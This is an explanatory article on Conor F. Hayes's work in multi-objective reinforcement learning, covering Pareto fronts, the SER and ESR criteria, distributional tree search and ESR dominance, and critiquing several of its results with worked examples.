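# Conor F. Hayes on multi-objective reinforcement learning and why scalar reward is not enough

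## Who is Conor F. Hayes, and why give an agent more than one reward?

Conor F. Hayes is a computer scientist who works on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to collect reward. Hayes did a doctorate at the University of Galway under Patrick Mannion, Enda Howley and Diederik Roijers, studying programs that pursue several objectives at once, such as generating power from a reservoir without flooding the people who live around it. The thesis, *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning & Planning for the Expected Scalarised Returns* (Hayes, October 2022), examines decisions whose outcome a person lives through only once, like a patient's choice of treatment. Before finishing it, Hayes helped write the field's standard introduction, *A practical guide to multi-objective reinforcement learning and planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues,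 2022), which explains when a designer needs several rewards and how to build a system that uses them. Eighteen researchers wrote the guide, including Hayes's three supervisors, with Hayes and Roxana Rădulescu of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel contributing equally.

Hayes has since moved to other problems. Hayes, Leno Da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Symbolic Optimization*, writing from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, described a system in which a neural network assembles mathematical formulas symbol by symbol and learns from how well each formula fits a dataset. By September 2025 Hayes was at Cognizant AI Lab, as one of three equal first contributors to a method for fine-tuning language models. Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, added random noise to all of a model's parameters, scored the altered copies, and shifted the parameters towards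 the copies that scored well. On an arithmetic puzzle the method beat two standard reinforcement learning algorithms on all seven models they tried. The bibliography of *Beyond the Best Guess* (2026) lists a further paper by Kajetan Schweighofer, Hayes and others, on how to stop models forgetting during such fine-tuning. Both the formula-builder and the fine-tuning method optimise a single score, so Hayes's case for several rewards belongs mainly to the Galway years. (The University of Galway's *Conor Hayes* page describes somebody else, a senior lecturer in computer science with a 2004 doctorate from Trinity College Dublin.)

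### Why a weighted sum can miss the best policy

A reinforcement learning agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. The environment then moves to a new state and the cycle repeats. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state, and the return is the total reward collected over one run of that policy. Researchers usually discount later rewards, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, with γ below 1. Ordinarily, each reward is a single number, called a scalar reward. Any two policies are then easy to compare, because either one has a higher average return or they tie.

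With several objectives, the agent instead receives a vector reward, a list with one number for each objective, and the return becomes a list too. Hayes illustrates this with a commute in which driving is faster than public transport but costs more. If the car trip comes out at (−25 minutes, −9 euros) and the bus at (−50, −3), neither is better on both objectives. Choosing between them requires a utility function, which turns each vector into one number for how much a particular user values that outcome. The function is linear, a weighted sum, if each minute saved is always worth the same amount of money to the traveller, but it is nonlinear if the traveller will lose their job when the trip takes more than forty minutes.

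Some policies can be ruled out even when nobody knows the utility function. The usual minimal assumption is that a user is better off whenever one objective improves and none gets worse. So if policy A averages at least as much as policy B on every objective, and more on at least one, no user has a reason to pick B. The remaining policies form the Pareto front. If the designer also knows that the utility function is a weighted sum, they need only the convex hull, a smaller set made up of the policies that are best for some choice of weights.

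A small example shows the difference between the two sets. Suppose an agent has three policies, with average returns of (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). All three are on the Pareto front. If the first objective has a weight of w and the second 1 − w, the policies score 10w, 4 and 10(1 − w). One of the two weights is always at least a half, so one of the outer policies always scores at least 5, and no choice of weights selects the middle policy. But suppose the two numbers are water deliveries to two villages, and the user judges a plan by the village that gets less. Then the middle policy is worth 4 and each outer policy is worth 0.

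In the example, however, an agent that tosses a coin before each run to choose between the two outer policies averages (5, 5), which is better for both villages than the middle policy's (4, 4). Hayes and colleagues state the general result that, where randomised policies are acceptable and the user cares about averages, mixtures of policies from the convex hull can serve every user who meets the minimal assumption. The middle policy is worth including only if the designer rules out randomising or if each run counts by itself. The thesis addresses the second condition, which is realistic because a village left dry this year gets little benefit from a good average.

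Researchers in the field know the problem from Deep Sea Treasure, a small benchmark that Peter Vamplew and co-authors introduced in 2011. It comes first in the guide's table of test problems. A submarine searches a grid for sunken treasure, and the richer treasures lie farther away, so the agent must trade value against time. Researchers know the exact Pareto front, so they can check what an algorithm has missed. In the original layout, the front curves inwards between its two ends, just as (4, 4) lies inside the straight line from (10, 0) to (0, 10). An agent trained on a weighted sum goes for either the nearest treasure or the richest, whatever the weights, and ignores the treasures in between.

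### The case against hand-tuned weights

Engineers mostly handle several objectives by combining them into one reward function. For a reservoir, they might set a large penalty for a flood, a small reward for each unit of power, and a small penalty for each time step when farmers get too little water. They train the agent, look at what it does, change the numbers and train again until the behaviour is acceptable. Hayes and colleagues raise five objections to this routine.

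One is that the engineer sees the results of only the weightings he or she happens to try, so the first acceptable policy may be far from the best available. The discarded attempts also use computing time that research papers seldom report, a point the journal version adds to the 2021 preprint by Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues. As evidence that an acceptable policy may not be the best, the guide cites two studies of a controller that has to engage a wet clutch quickly while losing little torque. The first study used one scalar reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several utility functions and found better policies, though this is evidence from only one application.

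The next objection is about who decides. Doubling the weight on power will not double the power output, because outcomes do not change in proportion to weights. The engineer therefore has to guess both what the government wants from its reservoir and what a given set of weights will make the agent do. The guide calls this "putting decision power where it does not belong: with the engineers". Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2022) developed only this one of the five objections when they condensed the guide into a short conference abstract.

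Their third point is that an agent with separate objectives can explain its decisions better. Suppose a household robot smashes a vase and its owner asks why it didn't swerve. An agent with a single learned value can report only that swerving would have lowered the value by 3.451. An agent that keeps its objectives separate can report that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by half a percentage point. The owner can then dispute either that estimate or how the robot ranked the two risks.

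The remaining two objections are that some preferences do not fit a weighted sum, and that preferences change, after which an agent with a single objective needs retraining. The first is a mathematical problem because most reinforcement learning algorithms rely on the Bellman equation, which splits the value of a course of action into the reward now and the value of everything afterwards, and so requires that rewards add up. Suppose the user who cares about the worse-off village sees a run that delivers (4, 0) in its first half and (0, 4) in its second. The totals are (4, 4), so the user's utility is the smaller total, 4. If an engineer tries to turn this preference into a scalar reward by giving the agent the smaller of the two numbers at each step, the agent's total reward is 0.

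These objections differ in strength. An engineer can answer the one about explanation by logging each component of the reward separately while still training on their sum. Blindness and retraining are largely questions of effort, because someone who works through the weights systematically and stores every resulting policy avoids much of both. The guide's survey of algorithms covers methods that do exactly this, and Hayes and colleagues concede in a footnote that these can look like the practice they attack. They reply, fairly, that such methods build up a set of policies for a later choice, while the hand-tuner stops at the first tolerable one. The argument about non-linear preferences is still the one that more diligent tuning cannot answer, and the argument about who decides has the least to do with algorithms.

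### Designing from the user's preferences

Early researchers on the subject tended to compute the whole Pareto front every time. This is safe because the front holds a best policy for every user who meets the minimal assumption, but it can take a lot of computation, and much of the front may interest no one. Hayes and colleagues recommend a utility-based approach, in which the designer first asks what is known about the user and then computes only the policies that could still be best given that knowledge. For instance, if the objectives are quantities of goods traded on an open market, utility is price times quantity, so the convex hull is enough even if prices change. The guide acknowledges that when the designer can establish nothing about the user or the permissible policies, this approach also leads to the Pareto front.

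The guide turns this into five steps:

1. Collect everything known in advance about the user's utility function, including whether the user cares about the average of many runs or about each run singly.
2. Decide which policies are permissible, above all whether they may involve chance. Patients would probably object to a random choice of medicine.
3. Derive from the first two steps what the algorithm has to deliver: one policy, the convex hull, the Pareto front or something in between.
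4. Choose or design an algorithm that delivers it.
5. If it delivers several policies, design a way for the user to pick one.

The number of policies needed in the third step depends on when the user's preferences become available. The guide distinguishes six scenarios. Roijers, Vamplew and two co-authors had described three of them in a 2013 survey, and Hayes and colleagues added the other three.

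| Scenario | Origin | How preferences enter | Example in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown utility function | 2013 | The function becomes explicit after learning and selects from a stored set | A wind farm whose wear and maintenance costs are poorly understood |
| Decision support | 2013 | A person selects from the set; nobody writes the function down | A council deciding how to run a reservoir |
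| Known utility function | 2013 | The function is available from the start; the agent learns one policy | A wind farm with a settled balance of power and wear |
| Interactive decision support | New | The user ranks possible solutions while the agent is learning | A traveller who cannot put a figure on comfort |
| Dynamic utility function | New | Preferences keep changing; the system switches between stored policies | Military purchasing under successive governments |
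| Review and adjust | New | The user selects, reviews the choice, and may revise it or the objectives | Traffic control in a city |

The dynamic scenario is not entirely new, since the guide cites earlier algorithms for preferences that change over time. Review and adjust departs further from earlier work because it lets the objectives change as well as the preferences. In the guide's example, a traffic system has a single objective for pollution, and a map of the results shows high levels around a school. Reweighting the original objectives can't address this directly, because a citywide total does not record where the pollution is. The designers have to split the pollution objective in two, one for the city and one for sensitive places, and compute the policies again.

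### The dam, step by step

The guide's worked example is a simulated dam. The state is the amount of water in the reservoir, and the action is how much to release at each time step. The two objectives, meeting downstream demand for water and avoiding upstream flooding, conflict because inflow is on average too small to cover demand. Keeping the reservoir full protects future supply but raises the risk of a flood.

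Hayes and colleagues assume nothing about the decision maker's utility function except that it rises with each objective. Because the dam runs the same policy every day, they judge a policy by its average results over many runs. They rule out randomised policies, since one might include some probability of emptying the whole reservoir onto the town below. Given these choices, the algorithm should return the Pareto front of deterministic policies, and these policies may depend on earlier events as well as the current water level.

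For the fourth step, they use Multi-Objective Natural Evolution Strategies, a relative of the method that Hayes later helped to apply to language models. The policy is a neural network with one hidden layer of 50 neurons, and the algorithm draws each of its weights from a separate bell curve. In each iteration, it draws 50 networks, runs each one ten times and scores its average return. The score is a rank plus a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for policies far from their neighbours. Policies that no other policy in the batch dominates rank 0, those undominated once the first group is removed rank −1, and so on. The algorithm then shifts the bell curves towards networks that scored well.

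After 30 iterations, 48 of the 50 policies lay reasonably close to the best trade-offs found, and 11 of them were undominated. For comparison, Hayes and colleagues trained a single-objective version of the same algorithm 30 separate times, each time on a weighted sum with randomly drawn weights. Most of those runs produced roughly the same plan, scoring about −1.0 for flooding and −10.7 for water demand. The multi-objective method used 15,000 simulated runs (50 policies, ten runs each, over 30 iterations), and the weighted sums needed thirty times as many with the same settings.

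The comparison favours the multi-objective method in one respect. Its score explicitly rewards policies for differing from each other, and the weighted sums have no such term, so some of the extra variety is built in. The way the guide measures progress is also a problem. Hayes and colleagues criticise the field's usual measure, the hypervolume, which is the volume of outcomes that a set of policies dominates. They prefer the utility that a randomly drawn user would get from the best policy in the set. At the seventh iteration, they report, this expected utility almost doubled while the hypervolume rose by only 30 per cent, which shows how the hypervolume can understate a gain. But they draw only users whose utility is a weighted sum. This excludes the judge in the village example, the kind of user for whom one would compute a Pareto front and not just a convex hull.

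The example ends before the fifth step, so no water authority chooses a plan. Elsewhere, the guide gives advice on choosing. It advises designers to test every policy again before they show the set to anyone, because a learning algorithm only estimates how well its policies perform, and those estimates are sometimes biased.

### Uses and criticisms in 2025 and 2026

Researchers writing in 2026 cite the guide as a standard reference, and some of them work on steps that it covers only briefly. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) proposes diagnostics for the fifth step, choosing among finished policies. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) concerns the fourth step. For users with non-linear preferences, the guide suggests that the agent also base its decisions on the rewards it has collected so far, so that it can tell, for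 instance, which village is behind. The paper points out that such an agent must keep receiving rewards once it is in use. A signal that is easy to obtain in a simulation may be hard to measure at a real dam.

A more basic criticism comes from *It's a matter of timescale* (Mertens, Alegre and colleagues, 2026), whose six authors include Roijers, Vamplew and Ann Nowé, who also co-wrote the guide. They object that the first step makes the designer choose between a user who cares about the average of many runs and one who cares about each run. They argue that a single problem can involve both, as well as effects within a single time step.

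Mertens and colleagues give the example of a workplace with three employees and three tasks that expose people to a toxic substance. A large dose in one day does immediate harm, while a month's accumulated dose and years of low exposure each do other kinds of harm. The daily dose is the toxicity of the task, reduced according to the worker's skill, plus some noise. At the most toxic station, the most skilled worker takes about 17.5 units a day, and the other two would take 28 and 56. In the model, a worker's daily utility falls by half at 25 units, which favours keeping the skilled worker there permanently. But over a 30-day month that worker would take about 525 units, and monthly utility falls by half at 400. Rotating the staff lowers the skilled worker's monthly dose but exposes a colleague to more than 25 units in a day. In this small, invented workplace, optimising for the day, the month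 or the long-run average gave different schedules, and optimising for all three together gave yet another.

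## What should an agent maximise when its policy runs only once?

When results vary from run to run, one can apply a utility function u either before or after averaging the returns. Under the scalarised expected returns criterion (SER), one averages first and then applies u, so a policy is worth u(E[R]), where R is the vector return of one run and E is the average over all possible runs. Under the expected scalarised returns criterion (ESR), one applies u to each run's return and then averages, which gives E[u(R)].

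Hayes explains the difference with a power plant that runs one policy every day. If the regulator caps carbon dioxide emissions for the year, clean days can make up for dirty ones, so the average matters and SER is the right criterion. If the regulator fines the plant for each day above a limit, each day counts separately and ESR is right. Suppose a policy emits 60 tonnes on half of all days and 130 tonnes on the others. Its average of 95 tonnes meets an annual cap equivalent to 100 tonnes a day, but the plant would break a daily limit of 100 tonnes half the time. The case for ESR is even clearer for a patient choosing a treatment, because there may be no later runs to make up for a bad first one.

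### When the two criteria disagree

The thesis shows by example that the order of the two operations can change the decision. A user with the utility function u = x₁² + x₂² chooses between two lotteries, L1 and L2, each of which gives returns on two objectives.

| Lottery | Possible returns | Average return | SER value | ESR value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | (4, 3) or (2, 3), each with probability 0.5 | (3, 3) | 9 + 9 = 18 | 0.5 × 25 + 0.5 × 13 = 19 |
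| L2 | (1, 3) with probability 0.9; (10, 2) with probability 0.1 | (1.9, 2.9) | 3.61 + 8.41 = 12.02 | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 104 = 19.4 |

L1 is better under SER, but L2 is better under ESR. With this utility function, the ESR value exceeds the SER value by the sum of the two objectives' variances, which is 1 for L1 and 7.38 for L2. L2 is better under ESR because its results vary so much, particularly with its one-in-ten chance of (10, 2). The margin is small, and L1 would be better under ESR too if that chance were 9.5 per cent.

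This user prefers risk because squaring makes variation in returns raise expected utility. A utility function that flattens out as returns grow would make variation lower it. The attitude to risk therefore comes from the shape of the utility function, not from ESR itself. The example is a modest result, because researchers had already assumed that the criteria could disagree for a single agent, and Rădulescu and co-authors had shown that they could in problems with several agents.

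If the utility function is a weighted sum, the criteria always agree, because the average of a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the averages. With a weight of 1 on each objective, L1 is worth 6 and L2 is worth 4.8 under each criterion. The criteria also agree when nothing is random, because every run then gives the average result.

The problem can arise with a single objective too. Suppose an agent must choose between a certain payment of 10 and a bet that wins 40 or loses 20 at even odds. Both average 10, so an agent that compares only averages has no reason to prefer either, but someone who can't afford to lose 20 has a reason to take the certain payment. In *Risk Aware and Multi-Objective Decision Making with Distributional Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), Hayes and four co-authors make the general point that an expected return can't account for the range of good and bad outcomes a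 decision may have.

### Why tossing a coin between policies does not solve the problem

One might object that compromise policies are hardly worth searching for, because a designer can get a good average by alternating between extremes, as with the coin toss between two water plans. *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (2019) defines this kind of policy, called a mixture policy, as one where the agent draws one of several base policies at the start of each run and follows it to the end.

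Solid mathematics supports the objection. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making*, by Roijers, Vamplew and two co-authors (2013, posted online in 2014), proves that if the designer mixes neighbouring policies on the convex hull, no other policy can match the mixture's average on every objective and beat it on one. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley give a numerical example in *A Demonstration of Issues with Value-Based Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2020), where an agent has to complete a mission quickly. A mixture that uses one policy 65 per cent of the time and another 35 per cent averages 0.9025 for success and −13.225 for time, beating a deterministic compromise policy on both objectives. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues on the same grounds that a search for fair policies should not be limited to deterministic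 ones.

These results all concern averages over many runs. If a mixture uses policy A with probability p and policy B otherwise, its value under ESR is p times A's value plus (1 − p) times B's. That can never exceed the value of the better policy, so mixing doesn't benefit a user who gets only one run. In the village example, the coin toss scores 5 under SER and the compromise policy scores 4. Under ESR, the compromise still scores 4, but the coin toss scores 0 because every run leaves one village dry. Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley concede that policies whose outcomes vary this much may not suit every context.

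Random choices can still help under ESR if the agent makes them within a run, as the 2019 survey notes. Suppose an agent makes two deliveries of 4 units each, can send each one to either of two villages, and can't remember the first when it makes the second. A fixed rule sends both to the same village, for a utility of 0. Tossing a coin before each delivery serves both villages half the time, for an average utility of 2. An agent that remembers the first delivery can send the second to the other village, and gets a utility of 4 every time.

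### Why the agent must track its rewards

Most reinforcement learning agents do without this kind of memory. When rewards simply add up, whatever the agent has already collected adds the same amount to every option, so it can't affect which option is best. The Bellman equation relies on this. Write R⁻ for the rewards accrued so far and R⁺ for those still to come. For a non-linear utility function, in general,

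max E[u(R⁻ + R⁺)] ≠ u(R⁻) + max E[u(R⁺)].

For instance, if the user cares about the worse-off village, an agent that has already delivered (4, 0) should next choose (0, 4) rather than another (4, 0), even though each is worth 0 by itself.

The usual remedy is an augmented state, which combines the state of the environment with the accrued return. Vamplew, Watkins and colleagues (2024) point out in *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that when the agent discounts later rewards, the augmented state may also need to include the time step. An agent could reach the same environment state with the same accrued return after three steps or after ten, and the discount on later rewards would differ.

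Tracking rewards once an agent is in use can be costly. In *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment*, Peter Vamplew and Cameron Foale give the example of a robot that folds clothes, which may train in a laboratory where thermal cameras and motion-capture sensors measure its rewards. An ordinary agent can then work without that equipment, but one that relies on an augmented state can't.

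A designer could instead train a model to predict the missing rewards, but Vamplew and Foale give an example where this goes wrong. One action gives a reward of (4, 0) or (0, 4) with equal probability, and the agent then chooses which objective gets 4 more. If the agent sees the first reward, it can always balance the totals and get a utility of 4. A model trained on past rewards predicts the average, (2, 2), which doesn't show which objective is behind. An agent relying on that prediction chooses correctly only half the time, and its utility averages 2. It would do better to take the alternative action, which reliably leads to (3, 3). Vamplew and Foale therefore advise designers who expect to lose the reward signal to train the agent on the model's predictions from the start, so that it learns to prefer the reliable option.

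An augmented state also doesn't help if the agent stores the wrong summary of future returns. Many multi-objective algorithms learn the average vector return of each action and apply the utility function to that average. Vamplew and colleagues test this on a choice between two actions, where utility is twice the first number minus the product of the other two. One action returns (7, −1, −5) or (7, −5, −1) with equal probability, and either outcome has a utility of 9. The other always returns (8, −3, −3), which has a utility of 7. But the average of the first action's outcomes is (7, −3, −3), which has a utility of 5, so the agent prefers the worse action. They ran 100 trials at each of many settings, and with learning rates of 0.7 or below, all but one trial ended with the wrong choice.

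### Searching through simulated futures

Hayes's two planning algorithms avoid this error by applying the utility function to complete returns. Both are forms of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses the next action by simulating many possible continuations. They need the user's utility function in advance and a simulator of the environment.

The search tree alternates between decision nodes, where the agent picks an action, and chance nodes, where the simulator draws a reward and the next state. Before each real action, the algorithm repeats four steps a set number of times:

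1. Selection: starting from the present situation, it moves down the tree, picking actions at decision nodes and letting the simulator draw outcomes at chance nodes. It stops at a decision node that has an untried action.
2. Expansion: it picks an untried action at random, adds a chance node for it, simulates the outcome and adds a decision node for what follows.
3. Simulation: it acts at random from there until the run ends, adding up the vector rewards along the way.
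4. Backpropagation: it adds this future return to what the agent has really collected so far, applies the utility function to the total, and credits the result to the nodes it visited.

The fourth step makes these searches suitable for ESR. In Fishwood, a test problem that Roijers and co-authors published in 2018, an agent divides its time between catching fish and collecting wood, and a meal takes one fish and two pieces of wood. If the agent already has two pieces of wood and the simulated remainder of the run yields one fish, the whole run is worth one meal, but the remainder alone is worth nothing.

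The two algorithms differ in how they pick actions during selection. The simpler one, NLU-MCTS (Monte Carlo tree search for nonlinear utility functions), scores each action by its average utility plus a bonus that is larger for actions tried less often. The score is v/n + C√(ln N / n), where v is the total utility credited to the action, n is the number of times the search has tried it, N is the number of visits to the decision node, and C sets the strength of the bonus.

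Distributional Monte Carlo tree search (DMCTS) replaces the bonus with several estimates for each action, called bootstrap replicates. Each replicate keeps a running total of utility, α, and a count, β, both starting at 1. Whenever a simulated run passes through the action, the algorithm tosses a virtual coin for each replicate and, if it lands heads, adds the run's utility to α and 1 to β. The ratio α/β is that replicate's estimate of the action's expected utility. If four runs through an action produce utilities of 0, 1, 1 and 0, a replicate that got heads on only the first two has an estimate of 2/3, and one that got heads on only the middle two has an estimate of 1.

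During search, DMCTS draws one replicate at random for each available action and picks the action with the highest estimate. This is a version of Thompson sampling, a standard way to balance trying new actions against repeating good ones. The replicates for a rarely tried action tend to differ, so the draw is sometimes high and the search tries that action again. As evidence accumulates, the estimates converge and the search settles on the best action. When the agent has to act in the environment, the algorithm pools all the data and takes the action with the highest average utility.

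DMCTS is "distributional" in that it keeps a distribution over estimates of expected utility, not over the returns a user might experience. In one of Hayes's tests, a single action returns (1, 1) or (0, 0) at even odds, and utility is the product of the two numbers, so every run has a utility of either 1 or 0. After 500 updates, the 100 replicates cluster around 0.5, which no single run can produce. A distribution over returns would stay split between the two outcomes however much data the agent gathered. DMCTS can therefore optimise for a patient with a known utility function, but the patient can't learn the odds of a bad outcome from its replicates.

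On a randomly generated problem with 20 states, the agent explored too little with one or two replicates. Performance improved with 10 replicates and again with 100, but not with 500 or 1,000. Running time grew in proportion to the number of replicates.

### How well the searches performed

Hayes tested both searches against two existing algorithms. Expected utility policy gradient (EUPG), which Roijers and co-authors introduced alongside Fishwood, plays complete runs and makes the actions from high-utility runs more likely. Its policy depends on the accrued return and the time step, so it also suits ESR. C51, a well-known algorithm for single-objective problems such as Atari games, learns a distribution over future returns.

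Each Fishwood run lasted 13 steps. At each step, the agent had a 25 per cent chance of catching a fish if it was at the river, or a 65 per cent chance of finding a piece of wood if it was in the forest. A meal needs one fish, which takes four steps on average, and two pieces of wood, which take about three, so even a perfect agent would average fewer than two meals. Over 10,000 runs, DMCTS reached the highest utility, followed by NLU-MCTS and then EUPG, while C51 never learned a consistent policy.

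C51 could not realistically have succeeded, because Hayes applied the utility function to each reward separately. A single step yields at most one fish or one piece of wood, neither of which is enough for a meal, so the algorithm received a utility of 0 at every step. Its failure illustrates the Bellman problem well but is weak evidence of how good the tree searches are.

The second test was a harder problem in electricity supply. A city has to meet its power demand for 24 hours from nine fossil-fuel generators, one of which the agent controls, and a wind turbine. From hour 16 a storm makes the wind unreliable, and each hour the turbine has a 15 per cent chance of producing a quarter less than planned and the same chance of producing a quarter more. The three objectives are cost, emissions and penalties for breaking operating limits, and the utility function multiplies them together.

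| Algorithm | Average utility in the power test (higher is better) |
|---|---|
| DMCTS | −1.54 × 10²¹ |
| EUPG | −1.75 × 10²¹ |
| NLU-MCTS | −1.80 × 10²¹ |

DMCTS again performed best, with a utility 12 per cent higher than EUPG's. Because the utility is a product of three quantities, an improvement of about 4 per cent in each would produce that gap. NLU-MCTS, the simpler tree search, learned faster than EUPG but ended slightly behind it, so tree search does not guarantee a better final policy. Hayes credits Thompson sampling for DMCTS's advantage over NLU-MCTS, which is plausible because the two otherwise work the same way.

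The comparison with EUPG is harder to interpret. Both tree searches are model-based, which means they consult a simulator before each action, while EUPG and C51 are model-free and learn directly from experience. Hayes tried to compensate by giving every algorithm the same number of practice runs from each state, two per time step in both tests. The tree searches also kept their trees from one run to the next. The results are good evidence for DMCTS where an accurate simulator exists, as it might for a power grid, but weaker evidence for its use in medicine, where nobody can replay a patient's illness thousands of times.

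Hayes reports that, in a further Fishwood experiment, DMCTS found a good policy for each of four other utility functions. But the results for each function are scaled between the lowest and highest utility that DMCTS itself reached. They show that it improved and then levelled off, but not how close it came to the best possible policy.

With Mathieu Reymond and the three thesis supervisors, Hayes also tested the searches on investment decisions in *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022). At each step, the agent puts between zero and three euros into a stock that may rise or fall. One simulated investor seeks risk and has a utility of max(0, x)², where x is the total return. The formula counts losses as zero because squaring them would turn them into gains. The other investor avoids risk and has a utility of √x, after the researchers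 add 150 to every return so that none is negative. DMCTS outperformed NLU-MCTS, the only other algorithm in the experiment, for both investors.

Adding 150 makes the second investor only mildly cautious about small sums. Starting from a return of zero, this investor would pay about 17 cents to avoid an even chance of winning or losing 10 euros, and about 19 euros to avoid the same bet with 100 euros at stake. The experiment therefore tests only mild caution unless large losses are common.

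Hayes supports both algorithms with experiments. In *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026) describe a related method, a tree search that tracks how often the agent has visited each state and taken each action there. They prove that, with enough computation, the search comes as close as the designer wants to the best policy for a chosen degree of risk aversion, including in problems with several objectives. The proof assumes that a small change in behaviour changes the objective only slightly, so it doesn't cover sudden jumps in utility, such as a fine that falls due the moment a power plant exceeds its daily limit.

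## Which policies should a user be offered when their preferences are unknown?

Both of Hayes's tree searches need the user's utility function in advance. When nobody can supply one, the designer has to compute a set of policies for the user to choose from. *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance* (Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a municipality that relies on solar farms and must either build a gas plant or add batteries. The municipality wants low emissions and a reliable supply, and it will build only once.

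If the user gets only one run, the Pareto front is not a safe set to offer, because it is based only on average returns. One lottery in the paper pays (−20, 1) or (20, 3) with equal probability. Another pays (0, 2) with 90% probability and (5, 2) with 10%. Their averages are almost the same, at (0, 2) and (0.5, 2), but only the first carries a risk of losing 20.

Once the utility function u is known, the value of each lottery is E[u(R)], and computing this requires every possible outcome and its probability. So the algorithm has to store each policy's whole return distribution, which distributional tree search does not do.

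### Comparing whole distributions

To discard policies without knowing u, Hayes and colleagues adapt a tool from economics called first-order stochastic dominance. It compares cumulative distribution functions. For two objectives, F_X(v₁, v₂) is the probability that policy X returns at most v₁ on the first objective and at most v₂ on the second. Low values are good, because they mean that poor results are unlikely. X ESR-dominates Y if

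F_X(v) ≤ F_Y(v) for every v, and F_X(v) < F_Y(v) for at least one v.

The ESR set consists of the policies that no other policy ESR-dominates. Hayes illustrates it with a five-armed bandit, where the agent picks one of five options (arms) and each pick is a complete run.

| Arm | Possible returns | Average | On the Pareto front? | In the ESR set? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0, 1) with probability 0.4; (5, 4) with probability 0.6 | (3, 2.8) | Yes | Yes |
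| 2 | (1, 0) with probability 0.85; (3, 2) with probability 0.15 | (1.3, 0.3) | No | No |
| 3 | (2, 0) with probability 0.75; (4, 2) with probability 0.25 | (2.5, 0.5) | No | No |
| 4 | (0, 1) with probability 0.8; (1, 2) with probability 0.2 | (0.2, 1.2) | No | No |
| 5 | (2, 0) with probability 0.7; (4, 5) with probability 0.3 | (2.6, 1.5) | No | Yes |

Arm 1 has the best average on both objectives, so it is the only arm on the Pareto front. But the cumulative probability at (0, 1) is 0.4 for arm 1 and 0 for arm 5, which never returns less than 2 on the first objective. At (2, 0) it is 0 for arm 1 and 0.7 for arm 5, so neither arm dominates the other. Between them, they dominate the other three. A user who cannot accept a zero on the first objective wants arm 5, but would never see it if the designer offered only the Pareto front.

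### Which users the test protects

Hayes and colleagues define ESR dominance as a ranking that holds for every user with a monotonically increasing utility function, which means everyone who prefers more of each objective. This is too broad. Let X return (1, 0) or (0, 1) at even odds, and let Y return (0, 0) or (1, 1) at even odds. At (0, 0), the cumulative probability is 0 for X and 0.5 for Y. At (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) the two are equal, so X ESR-dominates Y. But a user with u = x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂, who values each objective and gains extra utility from having both, has an expected utility of 1 from X and 1.5 from Y. An algorithm that prunes by comparing cumulative probabilities would discard Y, even though this user prefers it.

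The theorem behind the definition covers fewer utility functions than the definition does. For two objectives, it requires the cross-derivative ∂²u/∂x₁∂x₂ to be at most zero, which means an extra unit of one objective must be worth no more to a user who has a lot of the other than to a user who has little. In the counterexample the cross-derivative is 1, so the theorem does not apply. Hayes and colleagues state this condition in the theorem but omit it from the definitions that follow, and the thesis does the same. Hayes, Verstraeten and colleagues (2022) also omit it from their short abstract of the paper, which has the same title.

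The omission matters because many users want all their objectives met at once. For example, a user who judges a water plan by how the worse-off village fares would value X at 0 and Y at 0.5.

The 2021 paper offers an alternative test, which compares how likely each policy is to beat a given point by at least matching it on both objectives and exceeding it on at least one. Hayes and colleagues treat the two tests as interchangeable, which is correct for a single objective because the chance of exceeding v is one minus the chance of getting v or less. With two objectives, the tests can disagree. For example, X never beats (0.5, 0.5) and Y beats it half the time, so X does not dominate Y under the alternative test.

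The bandit result still holds. Every outcome of a discarded arm can be paired with an equally likely outcome of arm 1 or arm 5 that is at least as good, so discarding these arms leaves no user who prefers more of each objective worse off.

### A narrower guarantee and two larger sets

In *Distributional Multi-Objective Decision Making*, Röpke, Hayes and colleagues (2023) explicitly limit their guarantee to users who are "multivariate risk-averse", a term from a 1975 paper by Scott Richard. Given two lotteries, such users avoid the one that contains the worst possible outcome. They choose X over Y because Y might return (0, 0).

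Röpke and colleagues also remark that the ESR set implicitly assumes independent objectives. If the objectives vary independently under each policy, the broad claim is true, because dominance then reduces to doing at least as well on each objective separately. But this is a strong assumption for problems about trade-offs. For example, a power plant that produces more power than expected will usually also emit more than expected.

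Their replacement, distributional dominance, also requires X to have a strictly better distribution on at least one objective taken alone. In the counterexample, each objective is equally likely to be 0 or 1 under both policies, so X fails this requirement and Y stays in the set. The requirement also fixes a flaw that affects risk-averse users. For a user with u = x₁ + x₂, X and Y are both worth 1, although under the 2021 theorem on ESR dominance the dominant policy should be worth strictly more.

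The stricter test still doesn't protect users who want both objectives together. If X's first outcome improves from (1, 0) to (1.1, 0), X distributionally dominates Y, yet X is worth only 1.05 to the user who gets 1.5 from Y. The patient in Röpke and colleagues' opening example also wants both objectives together. One treatment gives effectiveness and comfort scores of (1, 0) or (0, 1) at even odds, and another reliably gives (0.45, 0.45). The patient's utility is the product of the two scores, so the risky treatment is worth 0 and the reliable one 0.2025, even though the risky one has higher average scores. The example is a good argument for keeping whole distributions, but the guarantee does not cover this patient because a product has a positive cross-derivative.

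Röpke and colleagues build two sets from the new test. The first, the distributional undominated set (DUS), contains every policy that no other policy distributionally dominates. It always includes the Pareto front, so a designer can start from it without knowing whether the user cares about the average result over many runs or the result of a single run.

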